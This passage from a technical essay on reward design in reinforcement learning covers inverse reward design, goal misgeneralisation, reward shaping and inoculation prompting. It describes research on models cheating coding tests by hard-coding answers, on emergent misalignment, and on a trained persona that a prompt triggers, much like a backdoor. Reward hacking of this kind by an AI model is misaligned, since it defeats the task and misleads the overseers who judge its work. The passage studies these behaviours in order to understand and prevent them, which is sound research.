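All of this assumes that the designer can evaluate any history correctly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes instead that designers make mistakes and cannot foresee every situation. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward does not account for, and drives through it.

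Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants. Let w* stand for the true reward, w̃ for the written one and M̃ for the training environment. Their model of the engineer is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

So a designer is more likely to write a reward that works well in the situations she has in mind, and a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

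Suppose that avoiding the grass on a training map takes 4 extra units of time, and that the engineer could have written either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". "Avoid grass" is worth −4 in either case, while "ignore grass" is worth −10 if grass does 10 units of damage and 0 if it is harmless. With β = 0.5, she would write "avoid grass" 95% of the time if grass is harmful and 12% of the time if it is harmless. A robot that initially considered the two equally likely and found "avoid grass" in its reward should assign a probability of 89% to grass being harmful.

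The same calculation leaves the robot's estimate of the reward for lava unchanged. The training maps have no lava, so "avoid lava" and "ignore lava" produce the same behaviour on them, and the engineer's choice between the two carries no information.

The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average reward is zero, and a robot that maximised the average would cross it whenever that was shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot consider a sample of possible true rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case result. In simulation, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. But this caution also makes it avoid unexpected things that are good, such as a pot of gold, and the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted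 sum of features the robot can measure.

The method also depends on an assumption about how the designer expected the robot to behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expected a nearly optimal planner. Under that assumption, the robot would infer from Sorg's reward for a life of 20,000 steps that the designer disliked fish. The inference could be correct only if it also accounted for how slowly the agent learns to fish.

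### Rewards that machines design

More recent work automates the designer's search. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a teacher program that revises the rewards as the learner's policy changes, so the same action can bring different rewards at different stages of training while the goal stays fixed. Unlike Sorg, Devidze wants the best policy under the new rewards to remain best under the original ones.

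*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A small model writes a reward formula that combines simple checks, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is in the required format. A second model trains with that reward and is then tested on problems it did not train on. Its success rate on those problems is the first model's reward, which the first model uses to learn, by policy gradient, which formulas produce good learners.

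On MATH, a set of competition problems, a reward for correct answers alone led to a score of 59.1%. Adding a reward for format lowered the score to 56.8%, and averaging all four available checks lowered it to 54.9%. The formulas found by the search led to scores of 60.5% and 60.9%. This gain is small, but the gains were much larger on simulated household chores of kinds not included in training. The success rate on these chores rose from 29.7% with a reward for success alone to 65.0% with one searched formula, and to 76.4% when the formula could change between rounds of training. The final models trained for no longer than the models they were compared with, not counting the search, which needs a training run for every formula it tries. These comparisons therefore show what Bratman and colleagues call weak mitigation.

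Other systems have a large language model write the reward as a computer program. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes the task much as Singh and colleagues did, with a fixed measure of performance and a reward that can vary. No formula connects the two, so the only way to evaluate a reward is to train a learner on it. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the attempts as a tree and prompts the model for a new reward function with a higher task score than earlier ones. In *EvoNav* (2026), which concerns robot navigation, the model receives the raw measurements for each attempt and can address a particular weakness.

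Rewards written for the same task can produce very different results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes eight reward functions that a language model wrote for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors. After equal training, the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The same study tested 30 refinements to systems that use language models to write rewards, and only four clearly helped, so there is still little general knowledge about what makes a reward easy to learn from.

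The study also looked at whether high scores meant good behaviour. On simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for tasks such as walking and crawling, but two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. The study is small, with only two raters, but the scripts show that the benchmark is at fault, not just the learned policies. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In these cases, the separate objective meant to represent the designer's goal was another reward function that someone had written, and it left out something the designer cared about.

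## The view that reward only reinforces

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes a network's weights but does not determine what the network then pursues. By this argument, it is usually a mistake to say that a system like the itch-scratching robot wanted its reward and did not care about the patient's arm.

Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods. He has since divided the argument into three claims:

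- Reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Agents trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly pursue the reward signal itself.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. The point about definitions could be true even if every trained agent pursued reward. The claim about what agents will pursue is a forecast, which experiments could refute. To make the forecast definite, Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A person who met this standard would rather have the brain's reward signal without the pizza than the pizza without the signal.

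### What an update does

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something that its recipient enjoys. In the policy-gradient formula, reward only helps set the size and direction of a change in the weights. The formula doesn't require the network to represent the reward or aim at it.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts a piece of trash in a can. To do this, the robot's network recognises trash, steers towards it and closes a gripper, and each press triggers an update that strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates, and it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so no update has strengthened that motive. If it now acts to get trash into cans, it even has a reason to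 leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

The last step assumes much more than the others, because it requires a robot that predicts its own training and already has a fairly stable aim. The point about definitions relies only on the formula, and few critics dispute it. In a review published with the essay, the reviewer agreed that some people do treat reward as the target by definition and that Turner was right to correct them, but had some sympathy with critics who thought he had gone too far.

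The claim that reward functions do not represent goals is more debatable. Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows that any discounted Markov reward can be read as a coherent goal, but Turner argues that reward does not function as a goal in training. A utility function ranks outcomes, while a reward function produces a series of updates that also depend on the situations the learner meets. Designers often choose rewards for the effect of those updates. Turner gives reward shaping as the clearest case, and Sorg's reward function that punished an agent for eating fish is another example. A reward of +1 for winning at Go is an exception because it matches the designers' goal.

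This dispute is partly about words, since someone can call the reward function an "objective" and still accept that it affects a network only through updates. Even if reward only reinforces, designers still have reason to care whether it ranks outcomes correctly, because a better reward is one of the strongest tools they have for changing what an agent learns.

### Agents that learned a neighbouring goal

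In the best-known experimental case, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not have reinforced one more than the other. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new conditions the agent still acts competently but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

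In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the same problem with many agents. They trained each agent to find an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. The reward was +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Most agents then trained for another 3 million steps with a different object as the goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 trained on one object and 96 on two in succession.

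To find out what the agents had learned, Brown and Young put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Each training maze had held only the goal, so nothing in training had settled these choices. They then gave each object a single score, much like a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agents reached first more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. The choices were therefore orderly enough to be called preferences rather than unrelated reflexes.

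Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. After the second stage of training, agents also still sought what they had learned to seek in the first, even when the two goals shared no features. Two agents with the same final-stage reward could therefore prefer different objects, depending on their earlier training.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history alone. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the network with ten "latent" numbers, w, one for each colour or shape. An object's value is

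v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features and S holds their saliences, meaning how strongly each feature registers with this kind of network. The larger v is, the more likely the agent is to go for the object. The model then simulates policy-gradient training on the latent numbers, a procedure that Brown and Young call latent policy gradients. Each update moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, so it affects salient features most, and the updates stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, where τ is a constant fitted to the data.

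In this example, "cross" has a salience of 2, "red" and "ring" each have a salience of 1, all the latent numbers start at zero, and training stops at a value of 5. The table shows how much each feature then adds to an object's value.

| Feature | Trained on red cross | Red cross, then red ring | Red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Ring | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

After both stages, a red ring is worth 3 + 2 = 5 and a red cross 3 + 4 = 7. Given both, this agent would choose the red cross about 88% of the time, although its latest training rewarded it only for red rings. "Ring" also ends up with less value than it would have had without the first stage, because red already supplied some of the required value. Brown and Young found both effects in their real agents.

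The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object. The model predicted preferences better than a version that ignored the first stage of training. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of those with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so most of the variation came from which objects an agent had trained on rather than their order. Brown and Young used one type of network and one algorithm, and ran each training sequence only once. The emphasis on shape probably reflects how image-processing networks of this type work.

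Treating the last reward function as the agent's goal would lead to wrong predictions about many of these agents. In this example, it would predict that the agent seeks red rings and has no interest in red crosses.

### The same answers under different instructions

Researchers can change only the instructions given to a language model while training still strengthens the same answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues did this in 2025, in reinforcement learning at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating on coding tests, leads it to misbehave in unrelated situations. They used inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same cheating still earned reward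 but led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere.

The more detailed tests use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers that researchers supply. The update for a single answer is the same as a policy-gradient update with an advantage of +1, so the tests are also relevant to reinforcement learning, although the model does not generate the answers itself.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Python problems. Every training answer cheated by returning the value needed to pass the one visible test. In some runs, the prompts asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. The researchers then tested the models on new problems without this request. Models trained with the request cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same answers without it. With two of the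 four wordings of the request, the model even solved more problems than it had before training.

The method also worked on restaurant reviews. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4, and every other review had 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that had learned to link ambience with high ratings did badly. Asking the model during training to rate ambience reviews higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

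One explanation follows from the update formula. In the two-action example, the gradient for the chosen action is 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy already gives it. If an instruction raises the probability of cheating from 5% to 90%, the gradient falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and the model learns much less from the example. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the cases they tested. But in the Python experiment, the instructions worked even though none of them made the untrained model cheat. Small changes in wording also had unexpectedly large effects. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

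Inoculated models still learn some of the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models rarely misbehaved by default, but they did so readily when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told "You write insecure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, such as a request for a direct and honest assistant, could also trigger the misbehaviour.

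In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When prompted to use that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten copies with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of their answers, but with it the rate was close to 100%. The copies often gave the name even when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character.

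In reinforcement learning, unlike in these tests, a model trains on answers it has produced itself. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculating instruction, then trained it on those answers. When they repeated the exact instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Similar or opposite instructions did not have this effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training a model on its own answers seems to weaken the hidden disposition without removing it.

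Someone who thinks that reward specifies the goal could reply that a language model's prompt is part of the state. Rewarding a cheat that the prompt asks for is then rewarding obedience, and a reward function over states and actions would distinguish it from rewarding a cheat that the prompt doesn't ask for. This is correct, and it makes "the same reward" less exact than it sounds. But the reward function still doesn't specify what a model should do with a prompt that never occurred in training. On such prompts, the models' behaviour depended on details of wording that no designer had meant as part of the goal.

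### Selection for reward

Turner disputes the usual argument that trained agents will pursue reward. According to that argument, training keeps changes that raise reward, so enough training should produce an agent that aims at reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that people aim to pass on as many copies of their genes as possible. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more copies, directly or through relatives, yet people mostly pursue food, sex, friendship and status. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it. If the goal in training is also the only red object, training that selects for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red objects.

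The comparison with evolution shows that the inference is invalid as it stands. But the comparison is only weak evidence that the conclusion is false, because people do care about having descendants and training differs from evolution in many ways.

Critics argue more convincingly that reward and the intended task almost never coincide exactly. Suppose a faulty test accepts a wrong program in one task out of fifty. A model that works out what the test will accept earns reward on that task even when it can't solve the problem, while a model that only tries to solve the problem does not. Over many tasks, updates should favour the first model. If so, Turner's reply holds only as long as nothing in training separates reward from what accompanies it, and with real graders something usually does. The first model's advantage may still be too small to matter if the habit of doing the task forms earlier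 or is simpler for the network to represent. Nobody has a general way to calculate which effect will be stronger.

Critics also point out that researchers themselves select for reward by keeping algorithms that earn more of it and abandoning those that earn less. As the field gets better at this, its agents may behave more like reward maximisers. But researchers also care about speed, cost and how many tasks a method can handle.

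### Whether the agent ever tries the button

Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest return. Turner objects that these theorems assume a learner that keeps trying every action in every state, whereas real learners learn only from what they try. If people explored that thoroughly, everyone would end up addicted to the most rewarding drug on the planet, however far away it was.

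What the trash robot learns depends heavily on whether it ever presses the button. Suppose it earns 1 for putting trash away, which its value function predicts correctly, and would earn 100 for pressing the button, which it currently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing on each attempt. Over 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that it never presses the button, in which case no update can reflect the 100. But if it presses the button once, a policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of another press to about 2%, and a second press raises it to over 99%. Turner accepts that early accidents would have this effect, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do.

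A robot that understood this might then avoid the button on purpose, as people avoid addictive drugs. In a later exchange, Turner gave the example of an agent that has learned to like raspberries and could fetch a blueberry that gives a hundred times the reward. If the agent foresees that the blueberry would change what it likes, it stays away. One objection is that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward, and would fetch the blueberry. What the agent does depends on how it evaluates its plans, which policy-gradient training does not determine.

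### Planners and learned learners

Planners are built to pursue predicted reward, and Turner exempts idealised ones from his argument. AlphaZero is a harder case because it combines search with a trained network that evaluates positions. Critics note that more search corrects more of the network's errors, and that playing safe when ahead, as AlphaZero does, is the right strategy for maximising a reward given only for winning. Turner answers that much of the program's strength lies in the network, so the whole system may aim at winning, or at something that goes with winning, instead of at the reward itself. Winning and reward always coincide in Go, so the program's play there can't settle the question.

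Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and neuroscience, had already examined agents between these extremes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, where he credits Vladimir Mikulik with the slogan "Utility ≠ Reward". Byrnes considers planners that cannot look up the true reward for an imagined action and have to learn from experience what tends to be rewarding. They evaluate plans by learned "desires", which a separate process adjusts whenever the actual reward differs from the predicted one. Such a planner is certainly trying to achieve something, but generally not the highest possible reward signal.

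Byrnes explains why an agent may learn about its reward signal too late to come to desire it. Suppose a child has learned that eating candy brings a reward of 10. Years later, the child learns that a certain signal in the brain also goes with that reward. Since candy already predicts the full 10, the prediction error is 10 − 10 = 0, and the thought of the signal becomes no more attractive. Psychologists call this blocking, and "ring" gained less value in the maze example for much the same reason. Byrnes still expects many agents to develop some desire for reward, but he considers a weak drive (wanting more reward, other things being equal) much more likely than a strong one (wanting nothing else).

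Policy gradients can also train a network that does its own learning. Suppose there are two levers, and pulling the left one gives a reward of 1 while pulling the right one gives nothing. A simple network learns to pull left, and keeps pulling left if the rewards are swapped after training ends. But a network with memory can be trained on many such swaps, with access to its past choices and rewards. After training, it switches levers when a few pulls give no reward, even though its weights no longer change. This network uses reward as information about what to do next, although a plain policy-gradient method produced it. So we can't infer from the training algorithm alone that a trained network won't pursue reward. This example doesn't show that the network would choose reward over a task, however, because getting reward is its only task here.

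### Models that already know what reward is

The coin and maze agents had no concept of reward to pursue. In 2022, Turner expected that most agents would also lack one early in training. He saw no more reason for a trash robot to begin by thinking about reward than by thinking about blue walls, if the room happened to be blue. He argued that by the time the robot had a concept of reward, updates would already have strengthened other aims.

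This argument fails for large language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning starts. Turner noted in the original essay that he had not analysed this case. In December 2025 he withdrew the argument and wrote that he now considered models more likely to pursue reward than he had thought in 2022. A model may have learned from its training text that clever AI systems try to get reward, and may act accordingly. Developers could probably also make a model prioritise reward by telling it to. Since the model can already reason about reward when reinforcement learning begins, updates can strengthen that reasoning like any other.

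Turner kept all three claims, and he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a reward optimiser. Many readers had taken the frequent cheating of recent models as a refutation. He replied that a model which hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to pass it, as the agent in CoinRun found an unintended way to reach the coin, and that neither case shows the model values the reward signal. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may only mean doing well by "reward", or may want reward as a means to something else. By his definition, the test is whether a model would give up the finished task to get the reward, and no agent in the coin, maze or inoculation experiments faced that choice.

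## Changing the reward without changing the goal

The obvious reward for a task often comes too rarely for a system to learn from, so designers add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. Some added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but others replace it with a useless one.

An agent starts in cell A of a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, and an exit beyond C. It can step forward or back, and it receives a reward of 10 for leaving. With a discount of γ = 0.9, walking straight out has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 4 for each step towards the exit, which raises the return from walking out to 18.9. But an agent that steps back and forth between A and B forever collects the bonus on every other step, for a return of 4/(1 − 0.81) = 21.1. The best policy is now to walk to C and then step back and forth between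 C and B forever without leaving, which has a return of 22.9.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to the account quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

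### Paying for differences

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives extra reward when it moves to a state with a much higher score and loses reward when it moves back. The theorem is that the same policies are optimal with or without these changes to the reward, whatever scores the designer chose.

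To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a history s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every later state. Mathematicians call this telescoping. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and takes the first term with it. If the task does end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The return of every policy from that state changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. A policy that was nearly optimal also stays nearly optimal, by the same margin. (Without discounting, the proof needs the further assumption that every policy eventually reaches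 the end.)

The table compares four rewards for the corridor. The last two add potentials for A, B and C to the original reward, and the exit has a potential of 0.

| | Exit reward only | Plus 4 per forward step | Potentials 0, 4, 8 | Potentials 8.1, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| C to exit | 10 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 | −4 | −1.71 |
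| C back to B | 0 | 0 | −4.4 | −1.9 |
| Return from walking out | 8.1 | 18.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Return from pacing between A and B | 0 | 21.1 | 0 | −8.1 |

With potentials of 0, 4 and 8, the agent still gains reward for each step forward, but it loses more for each step back than the step forward gained, so pacing back and forth has a return of zero. The rule about final states also matters. If the designer gave the exit a potential of −12 instead of 0, walking out would have a return of −0.65, and the best policy would be to stay inside.

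In the last column, the potential of each cell is its optimal value, the return that the best policy gets from there. Every correct move then earns 0 and every wrong move earns less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts perfectly. Klassen notes that such potentials would make learning easy. A designer who knew the optimal values would hardly need a learner, but designers can often approximate them, for instance by using the distance left to go. The last column would be absurd as a measure of what outcomes are worth, because the agent earns no more for escaping than for a correct step along the corridor.

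### The converse and its conditions

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for the case where a designer must choose a bonus without knowing how the environment works or what the task will reward. For any bonus that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some task reward in which the bonus makes a bad policy look best. The only other safe change under these conditions is to multiply all rewards by a positive constant.

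The converse rules out only a guarantee that holds without detailed knowledge of the task, so other bonuses can still be safe in a particular task. In the corridor, the 4 per forward step does no harm if leaving earns 15 or more, because the last step from C then brings at least 19, while pacing from C returns 18.9. Designers who know the task that well can check such a bonus. Some designers also want to change the best policy, as with the rewards that Sorg's search found for agents with too little time to learn to fish.

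### A hint about where to start

For learners that store Q-values in a table, potential-based shaping can be interpreted even more modestly, as a choice of initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One starts with some initial table and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical updates to their tables.

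The proof compares the errors from which the learners correct themselves. With shaping, the error after a move from s to s′ is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Without shaping, but with Φ already in the table, it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action and can be taken outside the maximum. The tables initially differ by Φ and receive equal updates, so they continue to differ by Φ. In the corridor with potentials 0, 4 and 8, suppose all other initial values are zero and the learning rate is 0.1. After one step from A to B, the shaped learner's entry for that step rises by 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36. The other learner receives no reward for the step, but its value for B starts at 4, so its entry also rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36.

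The two learners also behave alike if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state, as almost all common rules do. Adding the same Φ(s) to every Q-value in a state does not change those differences.

The added reward is therefore a first guess about how promising each state is, and experience gradually corrects it. It does not give the learner a new goal in place of the original one. Wiewiora suggests that designers with a table of states should put the guess in the table and leave the reward unchanged.

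A similar result holds for policy-gradient learners that train a value function as the baseline. If that function has learned to predict the original return minus Φ, the bonus and the changed prediction cancel, and the advantages are the same as without shaping. Shaping can then affect the policy only while the predictions are still wrong, which is usually much of training. That is also when help is most useful and a bad hint does the most damage.

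### The same best policy, but different learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much difference this makes. Their agent learned by policy gradients to cross a 9×9 grid to a goal, seeing only a small area around itself. A barrier with a single gap stood in the way, a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward, and reaching the goal earned at most 1.

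The researchers first gave agents a bonus for every step that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. In 20 runs, no agent learned either task. An agent that wandered until time ran out collected about 11 in bonuses, far more than the reward for reaching the goal. When the researchers put the same distances into potential-based form, agents in the wall task reached the goal in 97% of final test episodes, compared with 100% for agents without any shaping. The potential-based form prevented the earlier failure, but the distance information did not help the agents.

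In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable path raised the success rate from 76% without shaping to 93%. When agents without shaping failed, it was mostly because they never found the gap. The statistical evidence for faster learning was borderline when the agents saw a 7×7 area and stronger when they saw 5×5. The straight-line potential again brought no clear benefit, since a straight line often leads into the lava.

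The straight-line potential also led to more deaths early on, with 53% of training episodes ending in lava during the first 500,000 steps, compared with 23% without shaping. This happened because final states, including lava, must have a potential of zero, while all other states had negative potentials. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had used minus the distance to the goal. Halfway across, a step into lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy, but an inexperienced agent has not yet learned this.

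Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential also failed completely in the wall task when the agent saw only a 5×5 area, although all ten unshaped runs learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the bonuses favoured long episodes and reversed that effect, but two of ten new runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. These are small tasks with one algorithm and one set of settings, but they show that a change which provably preserves the goal can still make training fail. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states more generally that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount.

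The theorem is still useful when the designer does not trust the source of the hints. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that interprets images supplies the potential, and the best policies stay the same even if its judgements are wrong. This guarantee does not apply to rewards that language models write freely. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns especially against bonuses that an agent can collect at every step, since the agent can then get more reward by delaying the end of the task. A one-time bonus for a milestone avoids that problem, but it can still change which policy is best.

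Language-model training can also violate the theorem's assumptions. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool-using model for the change in an estimated outcome score between two points in its work, which is a difference of potentials. But the training program then normalises rewards within groups of answers, so the paper uses the theorem as an argument for the form of its reward, not as a guarantee. The potential may also change during training. The terms still cancel if the program subtracts exactly the score it added earlier for the same visit, but not if it has revised that score in between.

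### Which rewards are interchangeable

If different rewards can lead to the same best policy, someone who watches an agent act may be unable to tell which reward it had. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains in several such cases, assuming unlimited data and an environment with finitely many states. The table gives four of the paper's results.

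| What must stay the same | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Which policies are optimal in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| The behaviour of an agent that chooses better actions more often, with a fixed amount of randomness | Potential-based shaping, and redistribution between possible next states |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, multiplication by a positive constant, and changes to rewards the agent can never reach |
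| Noisy comparisons between all fragments of runs | Changes to rewards for impossible moves |

The first row allows many changes besides shaping. In the corridor, a reward of +1 for each step towards the exit and −1 for each step back makes the same actions best as the original reward of 10 for leaving. This change isn't potential-based and wouldn't be safe in every building, but it works in this one. The designer can therefore choose from many rewards that differ from the goal, as long as they want only the best policy, know the environment and have a learner that will find that policy.

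The last row allows almost no changes to the reward, partly because the comparisons are noisy. Skalse and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two fragments have similar returns, so the frequency of mistakes shows how much the returns differ. Comparisons without mistakes would show only which fragment has the higher return.

Redistribution, in the second row, causes problems when the environment changes. Suppose pulling a lever leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 5 in either room has the same average as 0 in the red room and 10 in the blue one, so the agent's behaviour does not reveal which of these rewards it has. If someone then rewires the lever so that it always opens the red room, pulling it is worth 5 under the first reward and nothing under the second, so the two rewards can now lead to different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues proved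 that a reward inferred from the original behaviour may take any value, on average, for actions whose consequences have changed.

### Why a reward can still be unique up to scale

This freedom to change the reward is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which leaves only the scale of a reward open. The theorem starts from preferences over all finite histories, including those that break off halfway, and shaping changes those preferences.

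Suppose two histories in the corridor each last one step. In one, the agent moves from A to B, and in the other it walks into the back wall and stays in A. If only leaving earns a reward, both histories are worth 0. Shaping with potentials of 0, 4 and 8 makes moving to B worth 3.6 and keeps staying in A at 0. The two rewards now give different preferences between the histories, so under the theorem they count as different goals. They rank policies the same way only because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears once the agent has left or enough time has passed. This fits the results of Skalse and colleagues, in which comparisons of all fragments rule out shaping but preferences over complete runs do not.

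Whether shaping changes the goal therefore depends on whether the designer cares if some unfinished runs are better than others. A designer who only wants the agent out of the building probably doesn't care whether an unfinished run stops in A or B. The reward for reaching B can then be whatever helps the agent learn, so it doesn't measure what B is worth to the designer.

### When means become ends

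Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for an increase in how promising its situation is. A designer could easily reward it for being in a promising situation instead, which sounds almost the same. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how bad the results can be. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else.

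Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, "move" takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state. With "stay", the agent can remain in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large number M at the terminal goal. The designer wants the highest long-run average reward per step.

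Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Suppose the designer adds a reward of +1 at the instrumental goal, to encourage the agent to go there, and leaves the other rewards unchanged. An agent that always moves then earns (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. So the best policy under the new reward is the worst policy under the true one. Any reward above 0.198 at the instrumental goal has this effect, even though 0.198 is only about a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal.

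The optimal value of each state, measured relative to the common state, makes the temptation clear:

| State | True reward | Relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 |

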